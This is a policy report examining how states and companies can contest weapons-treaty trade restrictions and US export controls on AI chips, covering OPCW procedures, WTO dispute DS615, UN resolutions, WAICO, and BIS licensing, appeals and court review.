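The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons but allows the civilian industry that could make them. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used in some inks but can be turned into mustard gas in one step. Article VI gives each party the right to make, trade and use toxic chemicals for purposes that the Convention does not prohibit, such as industry, farming, research and medicine. In return, the party must declare certain plants and open them to inspection by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Paragraph 10 of the article requires inspectors to avoid undue intrusion into permitted work, and paragraph 11, like the nuclear agreements, includes a duty to avoid hampering development.

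A chemical company may worry more about its recipes leaking than about interruptions. The OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* forbids inspectors to record incidental information unrelated to compliance. If a state alleges a leak, the OPCW's director-general must investigate promptly. He can discipline the staff responsible and, in a serious case, waive their immunity from prosecution.

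A dispute between a state and the OPCW over a leak goes to the Confidentiality Commission. The OPCW describes it as 20 people who do not represent their governments and who have experience in fields such as dispute resolution, data security and the chemical industry. The commission can also hear disputes that the conference of member states refers to it or that two states agree to bring.

None of these routes is open to a company, and paragraph 22 of the annex exempts the OPCW from liability for leaks by its staff. A company whose recipe leaked could get an investigation if its government asked for one, but no compensation from the OPCW. The OPCW's Confidentiality Commission seems to have had little to do, and the OPCW's description of it mentions no cases. The *Report of the First Meeting of the Commission* (1997) records that its members met for five days that September, and member states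 approved a revision of the *Operating Procedures of the Confidentiality Commission* in 2013.

Routine inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention cover only declared plants, but Article IX lets any party demand a challenge inspection of any site in another party's territory if it suspects a violation. The inspected state has no right to refuse and may get as little as 12 hours' notice before the team arrives in the country. A hostile government could use such a request to disrupt a factory or look inside a military base.

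Paragraph 17 guards against this by allowing the OPCW's Executive Council to stop the inspection if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope of the Convention. The Council must decide within 12 hours of receiving the request, by a three-quarters majority of all its members, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. The Council has 41 members, so stopping an inspection takes 31 votes. If both states have seats, only 39 members can vote, and nine abstentions are enough to let the inspection go ahead.

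The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which is not yet in force, has the opposite default from the chemical weapons rule. An on-site inspection can proceed only if at least 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's council approve. This requirement blocks more abusive requests, but probably some justified ones too. The chemical weapons rule allows some abusive inspections to avoid missing a real violation.

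A state that cannot stop a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention can still shield equipment and information unrelated to the Convention, although it must make every reasonable effort to demonstrate its compliance. Under paragraphs 22 to 24 of Article IX, the Executive Council then reviews whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection, and both states may take part. If the Council finds abuse, it must consider whether the accuser should bear some of the inspection's cost. Article IX does not mention compensation for a factory that lost production.

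No state has ever requested a challenge inspection, so these rules are untested, and nobody knows whether 31 governments could agree in 12 hours that a request was abusive. Governments may hold back because an inspection that found nothing would embarrass the accuser and help the suspect. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the US-led coalition should have requested one in April 2018 instead of launching air strikes.

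### The dispute over supplier groups

Article XI of the Chemical Weapons Convention covers trade in more detail than the NPT does. The parties may not maintain restrictions among themselves, "including those in any international agreements", that are incompatible with the Convention and would impede peaceful trade or science. They may not use the Convention as grounds for measures it does not provide for or permit. They must also review their own rules on the chemical trade to make them consistent with the Convention.

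Critics of export controls invoke these clauses against the Australia Group, an informal group that Australia convened in 1985 after Iraq had used imported chemicals to make poison gas for its war with Iran. Its members, now about forty governments, agree on lists of chemicals, microbes and equipment that require an export licence, and they tell one another when they refuse a sale. If another member then receives an essentially identical order, it is expected to consult the government that refused before approving the sale. The Nuclear Suppliers Group does much the same for nuclear exports. It formed after India's 1974 nuclear test, which used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

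The members argue that their controls carry out the treaties. Article I of the Chemical Weapons Convention forbids a party to help anyone make chemical weapons, and Article III of the Biological Weapons Convention contains a similar ban. A government can hardly comply without checking what its companies export. Coordination also makes sense, because otherwise a weapons programme could buy from whichever supplier had the weakest checks. Britain and the United States say they do not restrict transfers for legitimate work.

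Many developing countries see the groups as clubs that discriminate against states with the same treaty obligations as their members. The Chemical Weapons Convention has its own trade rules, which are strict towards non-parties but leave parties largely free to trade all but the most dangerous listed chemicals with each other. The Australia Group's controls apply to parties too, and cover chemicals that the Convention does not list, such as sodium cyanide, which gold mines use in large quantities. Critics see these controls as the additional restrictions that Article XI forbids. They can also cite a declaration Australia made for the group in August 1992, as negotiators were completing the Convention. The members undertook to review their controls, with the aim of removing them for parties in full compliance, but the controls are still in place more than thirty years later.

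The condition of full compliance weakens the critics' point, because membership alone is poor evidence that a buyer is safe. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, and OPCW investigators later concluded that its air force had used chemical weapons after that date. But the critics have a reasonable case where inspectors have visited a buyer's plants for years and found nothing wrong. A supplier that still refuses to sell ought to have some other reason.

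Article XI forbids only restrictions that are incompatible with the Convention. A refusal that keeps a precursor out of a weapons programme is plainly compatible, so whether a particular refusal is allowed depends on the facts and on who judges them. Exporting governments insist on judging for themselves. Supplier-group members also keep their refusal notices confidential, so a vaccine laboratory that cannot buy a fermenter (a tank for growing microbes) may never learn what the exporter suspected.

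If the dispute concerned chemicals, the laboratory's government could use the settlement procedure in Article XIV of the Chemical Weapons Convention. It could request consultations and ask the Executive Council to mediate, but it could go to the International Court of Justice only if the exporting state consented. An exporter with secret evidence has little reason to consent, and no such case has reached the court.

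Critics have had more success getting practical help. A 2011 decision requires OPCW staff to report annually on how the parties are carrying out Article XI. OPCW (2025) covers the year to 25 August 2025. The OPCW describes upholding the ban while promoting peaceful trade as "a very delicate balancing-act", but it does not rule on individual refusals. Developing countries have also taken the argument to the UN General Assembly, which has passed resolutions on peaceful uses.

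### Biology without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspectors and only a small support unit in Geneva, so complaints of obstruction under it are mostly about export controls and sanctions. Article X(1) gives the parties a right to take part in the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information for peaceful purposes, and Article X(2) repeats the duty to avoid hampering development. Cuba, Iran and Venezuela say that US sanctions breach these promises by keeping out medical and biological supplies.

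Article V of the Biological Weapons Convention provides for consultations between the parties, and Article VI lets a state complain to the Security Council that another has breached the Convention. In principle, a state could complain about a breach of Article X, but the United States, Britain and France could veto any action against their own export controls. Cuba and Russia have used these procedures to complain about alleged weapons activity rather than refused sales. Cuba requested a consultative meeting in 1997, when it accused the United States of spreading a crop pest from an aircraft. Russia used both articles in 2022 over US-supported laboratories in Ukraine, and the Security Council rejected its proposal for an investigation.

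The Russian complaint may itself have obstructed legitimate work. Ukraine and the United States replied that the laboratories did ordinary public-health work, which they had documented publicly for years. Several other governments warned that such accusations could deter countries from the cooperation that Article X is supposed to encourage.

In the 1990s, the parties began to negotiate a protocol that would have added declarations, visits and an international organisation. Export controls were among the hardest subjects. Some states wanted to abolish all restrictions on trade between parties, arguing that verification would make them unnecessary. There were also calls for a procedure to adjudicate export refusals. The Non-Aligned Movement, made up largely of developing countries, wanted a Cooperation Committee to monitor how states carried out Article X, but others objected to letting it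 assess compliance or prescribe new measures. The two sides also disagreed about whether Article III makes each state responsible for keeping its own exports out of weapons programmes or makes that responsibility collective. Collective responsibility would make it easier to justify an international panel that could overrule a state's export decisions.

By 2001 the negotiators had two drafts, a "rolling text" and a "composite text" meant to bring the parties closer to consensus. CBW Events, which reports on the Convention's meetings, notes that a number of non-aligned states rejected the way the composite text came about. The United States then rejected the entire negotiations, and in effect both drafts. American officials argued that the protocol would not catch a determined cheat and would put biodefence work and commercial secrets at risk. The dispute over refused sales probably slowed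 the talks, but the United States objected largely to intrusive inspection.

In 2022 the parties set up a working group to strengthen the Convention, whose tasks include designing a permanent mechanism for cooperation under Article X. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a series of daily reports by Richard Guthrie, shows that some importing countries still want to be able to challenge refused sales, while exporting countries still want to keep the decision for themselves. At the August 2026 session, delegates agreed on a paragraph about restrictions on transfers only after rewording it to recall what earlier review conferences had said, and one of its sub-paragraphs remains in dispute.

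The proposed mechanism would have a small steering group, a wider advisory group and a trust fund. Most of the agreement so far is on a body that would organise assistance but would not judge compliance or decide whether a refusal was justified. The vaccine laboratory's government could raise its concerns there and might obtain training or money, but it could not get an order that the fermenter be supplied. Even the assistance depends on how a dispute over donors is resolved. The United States objects to the fund accepting money from non-parties such as the EU, while the Netherlands has indicated that it would be unlikely to contribute on its own if the EU could not.

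The chair submitted the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) for the December 2025 session, and CBW Events reported that delegates had agreed on about half of the text by the end of that week. By late August 2026 the share was 93.5 percent, including passages agreed only informally. The talks are further from success than that figure suggests, because the remainder includes some of the hardest questions and no passage is final until every delegation accepts the whole report. The tenth session, the last before the group's mandate ends, is scheduled for 7–11 December 2026, according to the United Nations' *Session Program*. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the conference that created the group, warned in August that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

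### Routes for a complaint

Only governments can start the procedures below, except that the IAEA can also request arbitration.

| Complaint | Who may complain | To whom | Possible remedy | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear inspections interfere too much | The inspected state | IAEA Board, then three arbitrators | Discussion by the Board; a binding ruling, except on paragraph 19 findings | No arbitration when Fisher and Mayhew wrote in 2023 |
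| A state objects to a nuclear inspector | The inspected state | IAEA | A different inspector | Yes, for example by Iran in 2023 |
| A supplier refuses a nuclear sale | Any NPT party | NPT review conference | Political pressure | Protests, but no binding ruling |
| The OPCW leaks chemical secrets | The affected state | OPCW director-general; Confidentiality Commission | Investigation and staff discipline; no damages from the OPCW | The OPCW's description of the commission mentions no case |
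| A challenge inspection is abusive | The Executive Council acts on the request; the inspected state can join the later review | Executive Council | A stop within 12 hours; possible payment by the accuser | Never, since no state has requested an inspection |
| A party restricts peaceful chemical trade | Any party to the Chemical Weapons Convention | The other state; Executive Council; International Court of Justice if both consent | Mediation; a judgment only by consent | No case in the International Court of Justice |
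| A party restricts peaceful biological trade | Any party to the Biological Weapons Convention | Consultative meeting; Security Council | Consultation; Security Council action, subject to veto | Cuba (1997) and Russia (2022) used these routes for other complaints |

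## Where can a state complain that AI controls hold it back?

The peaceful-use clauses in the weapons treaties do not cover AI chips, so a government that objects to a US chip control has to take its complaint to a body set up for other purposes. Of these bodies, the World Trade Organization (WTO) is the most like a court. A member that thinks another has broken the trade rules they both accepted can ask for a panel, usually of three people, to rule on it.

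### China's case at the WTO

In October 2022 the United States began requiring licences to export advanced AI chips, and much of the equipment for making them, to China. On 12 December China requested consultations, the compulsory first step in a WTO dispute (DS615). Inquirer's *China starts WTO dispute against U.S. chip export curbs* quotes China's commerce ministry, which called the complaint "a necessary way to address our concerns" and said the US rules threatened global supply chains.

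China seems to have a good case under the ordinary trade rules. According to the US Trade Representative's page *Measures on Certain Semiconductor and other Products, and Related Services and Technologies*, China relies on the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) and on WTO agreements covering services, investment and intellectual property. Article I of the GATT requires a member to treat all other members as well as it treats the most favoured one. Article XI forbids most restrictions on exports other than duties and taxes. Requiring an American company to get a licence to export to China but not to Britain is hard to reconcile with either article, so the outcome would probably depend on the GATT's exception for national security.

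Nobody has yet ruled on that question. The US Trade Representative's office lists DS615 as pending, and no panel appears to have heard it, although China could have requested a panel after 60 days of unsuccessful consultations. Other countries can join consultations only if the responding government agrees that they have a substantial trade interest. Taipei Times (2023) reported that the United States refused to let Russia join in February 2023, citing the invasion of Ukraine.

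China moved faster when it challenged US clean-energy tax credits. WTO Center's *United States* shows that China requested consultations in March 2024 and a panel that July. One can only guess why it has waited over chips. It may expect to lose on security grounds, or to win a ruling that the United States can block. China also restricts its own exports, such as rare earths, and might not want a panel to define the limits of such controls.

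### What the security exception leaves to the state

Article XXI(b) of the GATT lets a member take any action it "considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests", provided that the action concerns nuclear materials, concerns goods that supply a military establishment (including arms), or is taken in time of war or "other emergency in international relations". Article XXI(a) also lets a member withhold information if it considers that disclosure would harm those interests, so a panel might never see the intelligence behind a chip control.

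For decades, governments disagreed about whether the word "considers" left the entire judgement to the state that invoked the exception. A WTO panel first ruled on this in April 2019, as *Russia—Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit* explains. Russia had restricted road and rail traffic from Ukraine across its territory to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. When Ukraine complained, Russia replied that the exception was "totally self-judging" and that the panel had no jurisdiction. The panel disagreed, and its central holding, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2019), was that Article XXI(b) requires an objective evaluation of whether a member has met the exception's conditions.

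The panel decided for itself whether there was an emergency, which it defined as armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state. It let Russia define its own essential security interests, but required good faith and suggested that a state should explain those interests more fully the further the emergency is from war. It then asked only whether the restrictions were so remote from the emergency that they could not plausibly protect Russia, found that they were not, and ruled in Russia's favor.

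*Separating the Political from the Economic*, a paper on the ruling, argues that the ruling allows later panels to review possible abuses of the exception. Such review would help against a government that called an ordinary trade barrier a security measure. It would help much less against excessive restrictions, because the panel left Russia to decide whether its measures were necessary. A chip control could block far more legitimate work than it needed to and still plausibly protect the United States.

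Later panels were stricter about what counts as an emergency. Herbert Smith Freehills' *Landmark ruling on the WTO national security exception* suggested that the United States might need to reconsider its own argument that the exception was self-judging. It did not, and in December 2022 it lost cases over its steel and aluminium tariffs and over a requirement to label goods from Hong Kong as made in China. The first of those rulings came three days before China filed DS615. In the Hong Kong case, the panel looked for something close to a breakdown in relations, which would be hard to show between countries that trade as much as the United States and China. For chips, however, the United States could rely on the heading for military supplies, which requires no emergency.

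### How an appeal can block a ruling

Even a victory might have no legal effect, because the losing side can appeal to the WTO's Appellate Body. That body needs three members to hear a case and has had fewer since December 2019, because the United States has blocked appointments under presidents of both parties. American officials complain that the body missed its deadlines, treated its earlier decisions as binding precedent and exceeded its powers in other ways.

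A panel's report becomes binding when the WTO's members adopt it, and they cannot do so while an appeal is pending. The WTO's appeals body cannot sit, so an appeal suspends the report indefinitely. The United States appealed the steel and Hong Kong rulings in January 2023 and kept its measures. China, the EU and some other members have agreed to use arbitrators for appeals between themselves, but the United States has not joined.

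If a ruling against the chip controls did take effect, the WTO would recommend that the United States bring them into line with its obligations. If the United States did not do so within a reasonable time, China could seek permission to retaliate, for example by raising tariffs, up to the value of the continuing harm. The WTO does not ordinarily award damages for past losses or suspend a measure while a case is pending. A small country would gain little from permission to retaliate, because retaliating would probably hurt its own importers more than it hurt the United States.

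### Votes at the United Nations

Small countries have more influence in the UN General Assembly, where every state has one vote, but the Assembly can only make recommendations. In December 2021 it adopted resolution 76/234, a Chinese proposal on cooperation in peaceful uses of technology. In it, the Assembly expressed concern about undue restrictions on exports to developing countries and urged states not to keep any restrictions that conflict with their treaty obligations. About eighty states voted for the resolution, more than fifty voted against it, and many abstained.

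The debate resembled the one over the supplier groups. China argued that some governments use security as a pretext, and the United States and its allies replied that the resolution would weaken export controls by presenting them as obstacles to development. The Assembly adopted another resolution on the subject, 77/96, in December 2022, but the two sides still largely disagreed.

Resolution 78/311, on building AI capacity in developing countries, passed without a vote in July 2024. China drafted this one too, and more than 140 states sponsored it. It calls for training, technical help and a "non-discriminatory business environment" for AI. Governments on both sides of the chip dispute could support that wording because it does not condemn any particular control. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, still criticised US restrictions at the adoption.

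UN resolution 79/325, from August 2025, set the terms for two AI bodies. The Independent International Scientific Panel assesses research, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments and others together to discuss policy. Neither has a procedure for receiving complaints. A minister could criticise a chip control at the Dialogue, which first met in July 2026, but nobody there could investigate the control or order a change to it. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, thinks these UN initiatives cannot produce binding rules on AI.

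Stauffacher (2026), in *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, proposes additional tasks for both bodies. The Scientific Panel would regularly review the compute threshold in a future treaty, and governments would use the Dialogue to negotiate safety duties together with access to AI. The panel's reviews could correct a threshold that had become too low, but they would not decide whether a particular country had been treated fairly.

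The UN's International Court of Justice can issue binding orders, but only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction. Iran relied on a 1955 friendship treaty with the United States to challenge American sanctions. In October 2018 the court ordered the United States to remove obstacles to exports of medicine, food and aircraft safety parts while the case continued, a kind of interim relief that the WTO does not offer. The United States announced the same day that it would end the treaty. A country with a similar treaty could challenge controls on AI chips in the same way, although it would probably face a security exception there too.

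### China's new AI organisation

China has also created its own forum. On 16 July 2026, 29 states signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, reported in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* that the total had reached 37 by early August, including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya, South Africa and Iran. SESEC also noted that WAICO was still settling its leadership and governance. *WAICO emerges* (Hárs, 2026) notes that the United States, every EU member, Japan and South Korea stayed out.

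The agreement takes effect after three ratifications. Magliveras reports that its purposes include an "open, fair, just and non-discriminatory environment" for AI development, a phrase that a government could quote against a chip control. However, the agreement provides for only two organs, a Council of member states and a Secretariat, and he mentions no procedure for complaints or disputes. He does not discuss every article, so there could be a clause on disagreements about the agreement itself. Such a clause would not bind the United States, which is not a member.

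A member could ask the Council to criticise a control. The Council tries to reach consensus but can decide by two-thirds of those present and voting if at least two-thirds of all members attend. If all 37 states ratified and the minimum of 25 attended and voted, 17 votes would be enough. The resulting statement would carry only political weight.

WAICO may be more useful to a country that wants another supplier. One of its functions is to match members' needs with what other members can provide, so a university that could not buy American chips might be offered Chinese ones, or help with an openly released model. The research could then go ahead without anyone deciding whether the American refusal was justified. The university could also become dependent on China, and SESEC considers it an open question whether members will adopt Chinese-led standards.

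Some scholars want an organisation with stronger legal powers. In Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026), Jianyun Huang of Sun Yat-sen University proposes a WAICO with binding safety standards, compliance monitoring and dispute resolution. Huang's design would also attach technology-sharing terms to licences for some high-risk systems. This design might offer a state more than the signed agreement does, but only if the countries that control the most advanced chips joined.

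### The AI Diffusion Rule

The broadest US chip control so far did not last long enough for an international body to review it. The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, a week before it left office. The rule let 18 close allies buy advanced chips with few limits and shut out countries under US arms embargoes, including China and Russia. It capped most other countries, such as India, Portugal and Kenya, at the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s each for 2025 to 2027. A government could double its cap by agreeing to US security terms, and approved data-centre companies had separate allowances.

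American officials wanted to stop China from obtaining restricted chips through third countries or renting them there. When the Commerce Department introduced the 2022 controls, it said China used such technology to build advanced weapons, improve military planning and commit human-rights abuses. On this view, exporters cannot rely on a buyer's promise of civilian use, partly because the buyer may resell the chips. The Diffusion Rule was also meant to keep the most capable AI systems in places whose security the United States trusted. Supporters argue that such controls must take effect before a rival has stockpiled the chips, which leaves little time for hearings.

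Critics doubt that US export controls aim only at security. A law-journal note, *President Biden Adds, Increases, and Maintains Tariffs on Chinese Goods*, describes them as part of an effort to hamper China's development of high-technology industries. Xi Jinping made a similar complaint in Shanghai in July 2026. He opposed stretching the idea of national security in AI and putting one country's security above that of others, according to a Greek news report, InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026).

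For many developing countries, the objection is also about their future. In its 2023 Havana declaration, the Group of 77, a large coalition of developing countries, rejected technological monopolies that hold back its members' development. Stauffacher warns that most nations will not accept a binding treaty on extreme AI risks if countries that already have the technology seem to be "pulling up the ladder behind them". He would limit binding rules to systems that are trained with at least 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP and also show exceptional capability. The weather group's run would use about 1/2,500 of the compute at the bottom of that range.

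Stauffacher also describes obstacles unrelated to export controls, such as unreliable electricity, poor internet connections and a shortage of engineers. With their servers and cooling, 50,000 H100s would need roughly 70 megawatts, so the cap probably mattered little to many poor countries in the short term. It was a more serious limit for India and the Gulf states, which were planning large data centres. The rule also exempted orders of up to about 1,700 H100s a year for each buyer, so the weather group's sixteen chips would have qualified.

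Complaints began at once. The European Commission objected because the rule listed ten EU members as close allies but put caps on the other seventeen. It said the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. Nvidia also campaigned against the rule. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with most of it, the Trump administration announced it would withdraw the rule and not enforce it. The Commerce Department said the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status.

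No tribunal had found the caps unlawful or excessive. It is hard to say how much the foreign complaints contributed, because American companies wanted the same outcome and President Trump was in the Gulf that week promoting technology deals. Still, the affected governments got relief in four months, while DS615 has gone more than three years without a ruling. But they got no finding that would bind a later administration, and the earlier licensing rules for countries such as Saudi Arabia and Vietnam stayed in force.

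Bargaining favours states that have something to withhold. In October 2025 China announced broad new controls on rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. Under a truce the next month, China suspended those controls, and the United States agreed to a one-year suspension of a rule that had extended its export blacklist to companies at least half owned by listed ones. Kenya and Portugal had no comparable leverage over the Diffusion Rule, and their caps ended because Washington dropped the rule for everyone.

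## How can a company contest a US export control?

A company has a more direct route than a foreign government. It can apply for a licence and, if BIS refuses, appeal within the Commerce Department. Suppose an American computer maker wants to ship the weather group's sixteen H100s to a university in Saudi Arabia. The company files an application through BIS's website, describing the chips, their intended use and everyone involved in the sale.

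### A 90-day timetable

*Administration of Export Controls* (Clinton, 1995), or Executive Order 12981, lets the Departments of State, Defense and Energy review any licence application and sets a time limit for each stage. BIS first has nine days to ask for missing information, tell the company that it needs no licence, decide the case itself or refer it to the other departments. A department that wants a refusal must give its reasons and cite the law it relies on. If a department sends no properly reasoned recommendation within 30 days, BIS can assume that it does not object.

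When the departments disagree, the case goes to the Operating Committee. The Commerce Secretary appoints the committee's chair, who usually decides alone. A department that disagrees with the decision can appeal to a committee of assistant secretaries, then to a board of cabinet members, and finally to the President.

| Stage | Who decides | Days allowed | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check and referral | BIS | 9 | 9 |
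| Recommendations | State, Defense and Energy | 30 | 39 |
| First dispute stage | Chair of the Operating Committee | 14 | 53 |
| Second dispute stage | Advisory Committee on Export Policy, by majority | 5 to appeal, 11 to decide | 69 |
| Third dispute stage | Export Administration Review Board, by majority | 5 to appeal, 11 to decide | 85 |
| Final appeal | President | 5 to appeal, no limit to decide | 90 |

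Under *Part 750*, the Bureau of Industry and Security's licensing rules, a company may present information in person at an open session of the Operating Committee. Only government departments can appeal the chair's decision, so if the chair decides against the company and no department objects, the decision stands.

The review can also take much longer than 90 days, because the clock stops while the company answers questions, while officials check the buyer abroad, and while they wait for assurances from a foreign government. If BIS returns an application because of an unresolved defect, the clock starts again when the company resubmits it.

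A company has little recourse when officials miss the deadline. Clinton's order expressly creates no rights enforceable against the government. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, in *Title 50* of the U.S. Code, requires "expeditious" decisions and openness with applicants about the status of their cases, but it endorses the order's procedures only as "the sense of Congress", which is advisory. *Meeks, Issa Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Address Historic Backlog*, from the House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats, describes a bill that would direct BIS to decide within 90 days.

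### Waiting times and refusals

The official average processing time was 62 days in 2025, up from 38 in 2023. Most of that increase happened before the Trump administration took office, although critics often blame its management for all of it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* for 2025, which counts about 30,500 processed applications, gives an average of 60 days for 2024.

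Some exporters wait far longer than the average. A third of respondents to a CSIS survey reported average waits of more than 300 days, and the US-China Business Council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (2026) found that some applications had been pending for one to two years. Only 30 percent of the Council's respondents thought BIS followed its own procedures and timelines to a great or moderate extent, compared with 47 percent for the other export-control agencies. Pre-shipment checks on foreign buyers explain little of these delays, since BIS made only 54 in fiscal 2025.

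One current and two former employees, speaking anonymously in WXXI News' *The White House's preferred economic tools are hitting snags* (2026), gave another explanation. They said Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary who runs BIS, screens every application himself for fear of a wrong decision. At the 2025 volume, that would be about 120 applications each working day. Kate Koren, a former BIS official, instead blamed staff turnover and a policy that swings between protecting technology and promoting exports. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren asked whether the two lower dispute committees were still meeting regularly.

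Outright refusals seem rare. According to JCtrans, a freight-trade site, BIS denied 2 percent of the 37,943 applications it received in fiscal 2023. Transport Topics put approvals that year at 85 percent. BIS presumably returned most of the remaining 13 percent or so without a decision. The 2025 report gives no denial rate.

### Appealing a refusal

If BIS intends to refuse a license for the weather group's chips, it must notify the computer maker within five days of deciding. The notice must give the legal basis, name an official who can discuss the case, and describe any changes that might lead BIS to approve the application, such as closer supervision of the machine. It must also give the specific reasons, unless national security or foreign policy prevents it. The company has 20 days to reply. Unless BIS tells it otherwise, the refusal becomes final 45 days after the notice, and the company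 then has 45 more days to appeal.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 756* lets the company appeal to the Under Secretary. "Any person directly and adversely affected" may appeal, so the Saudi university could argue that it has standing even though it was not the applicant. The appeal is a merits review because the Under Secretary can reconsider the whole case and take new information into account. He may grant an informal hearing and must give written reasons, but he only has to decide "within a reasonable time". The refusal stays in force unless he suspends it, and a suspension would not by itself give the company a licence.

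The weakness is that the Under Secretary is reviewing his own bureau. If the employees' account is right, he may have personally held up the application. He can delegate the appeal, but only to another BIS official. A company whose application is still undecided has a different problem, because the appeal period starts with a written notice, which the company has not received.

Nobody can use this procedure to appeal a regulation, most penalties, a refusal to take a company off the Entity List or two similar lists, or a decision on whether a licence exception for close allies covers certain military equipment. Companies can ask the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to change a regulation at any time, but BIS does not have to consult them before making one. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), scheduled for publication on 19 November, requires licences for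 advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for many US-headquartered companies. It takes effect on publication, and the public then has 60 days to comment.

### The Entity List

The Entity List names foreign companies and other organisations that US officials consider a risk to national security or foreign policy. Exporters need a licence to send them controlled goods, and often ordinary goods as well. A listed company can write to the End-User Review Committee to argue for its removal. The committee includes officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury. It can add a name by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one, so a single department can keep a company on the list unless a higher committee overrules it.

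Some removals have more to do with diplomacy than with the evidence against a company. In January 2025 BIS took three Indian nuclear organisations off the list to support closer cooperation with India. BIS reports 142 additions for 2025 but gives no total for removals or rejected requests, so outsiders can't calculate a success rate. According to Warren's letter, BIS added nobody between 9 October 2025 and late July 2026.

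A supplier can still apply for a licence to sell to a company that stays on the list. But BIS granted only 16 new licences for listed companies in the last nine months of 2025, and says these were only for unusual situations, such as winding down operations in sanctioned countries. BIS says it granted more than 2,100 under the Biden administration, most of them for the Chinese technology companies SMIC and Huawei, and it regards those approvals as rubber-stamping.

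### Foreign availability and trusted buyers

An exporter can also argue that a control is pointless because buyers can already get the item abroad. Under Part 768 of the export regulations, the exporter must show that a comparable foreign product is actually available in quantities large enough to make the control ineffective. Even then, the President can keep the control on national security grounds. For the H100s, the computer maker would need evidence that a supplier such as Huawei could provide similar chips in volume.

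The Part 768 route may not be open for AI chips, because it covers controls that BIS imposes for "national security" reasons, and BIS places its main AI-chip controls under a separate heading, "regional stability". The exporters who told the US-China Business Council about foreign competitors can still raise that competition in an application or a reply to a notice, but officials would not have to make a formal finding on it.

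Large data centres can seek approval before ordering anything. The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization*, a 2024 rule, lets exporters ship chips to an approved centre under one general authorisation. According to Export Compliance Daily (2024), the host government must assure Washington that the technology will be secure. BIS's rules call for a decision on such requests within 30 days.

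This would help the weather group, which wants one small machine, only if it could rent time at an approved centre. Approval is also easy to lose. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security removed Intel, Samsung and SK hynix plants in China from an older version of the programme, which the bureau had come to see as a loophole.

### Is-informed letters

All the steps so far depend on companies being able to read the rules and work out whether they need a licence. But BIS can also impose a new licence requirement on a single company immediately, by sending it an is-informed letter. Several sections of Part 744 of the regulations allow this where BIS sees an unacceptable risk, for example that an export will help a foreign army. An official can give the notice orally if a written version follows within two working days. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes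 the letters as confidential, though companies sometimes disclose them to their investors.

The letter does not formally ban the export. The company may apply for a licence, which State, Defense and Energy can then review in the usual way. These departments need not agree to the letter itself, as Kessler told a House committee in July 2026, according to S&P Global (2026). So one department can stop the exports immediately, but the company has to go through four to resume them. Part 756 does not list these letters among the decisions that companies cannot appeal, so a recipient could probably appeal, but again to the Under Secretary.

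In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip to China, and Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion. That summer, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia H20 GPUs reportedly caught up in U.S. Commerce Department's worst export* reported that Nvidia's licence applications were stuck in what officials called the worst backlog in more than thirty years. On 29 May 2025 Synopsys, which makes chip-design software, received a letter from BIS restricting its sales to China. BIS withdrew the restriction on 2 July, during trade negotiations with Beijing. In June 2026 it used another such letter to restrict two of Anthropic's models.

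A private letter can be the right way to stop one dangerous shipment, because a public rule would warn the buyer and give it time to stockpile. Private letters are harder to defend as a way of making general policy. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee, complained that the government increasingly uses them when it should be writing rules that apply to everyone.

### What the courts can review

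People who challenge a federal agency usually rely on the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which lets a court set aside an arbitrary decision or compel one that the agency has unreasonably delayed. Section 4821 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code, part of the Export Control Reform Act, exempts most export-control decisions from the APA. One exception is civil penalties, which require a formal hearing. A company accused of a violation therefore gets more procedural protection than one applying for an export license.

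Export controls' exemption from the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) can decide a case. In January 2021 the Pentagon put Xiaomi, a Chinese phone maker, on a separate blacklist that the APA did cover. A federal judge suspended the listing two months later, finding the Pentagon's evidence and explanation inadequate, and the government soon agreed to remove the company.

Courts can still hear claims that an agency violated the Constitution or exceeded its powers, but the test for the second kind of claim is strict. Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company that BIS had put on the Entity List over alleged forced labour, argued that the 2018 Act did not permit listings on human-rights grounds. In 2022 the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the listing because the company was unlikely to show that BIS had plainly violated a clear and mandatory limit on its power. In another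 case in 2025, the Supreme Court compared claims that an agency exceeded its powers to a "Hail Mary pass". Constitutional claims are also difficult for foreign companies, because those without property or a presence in the United States may have no constitutional rights.

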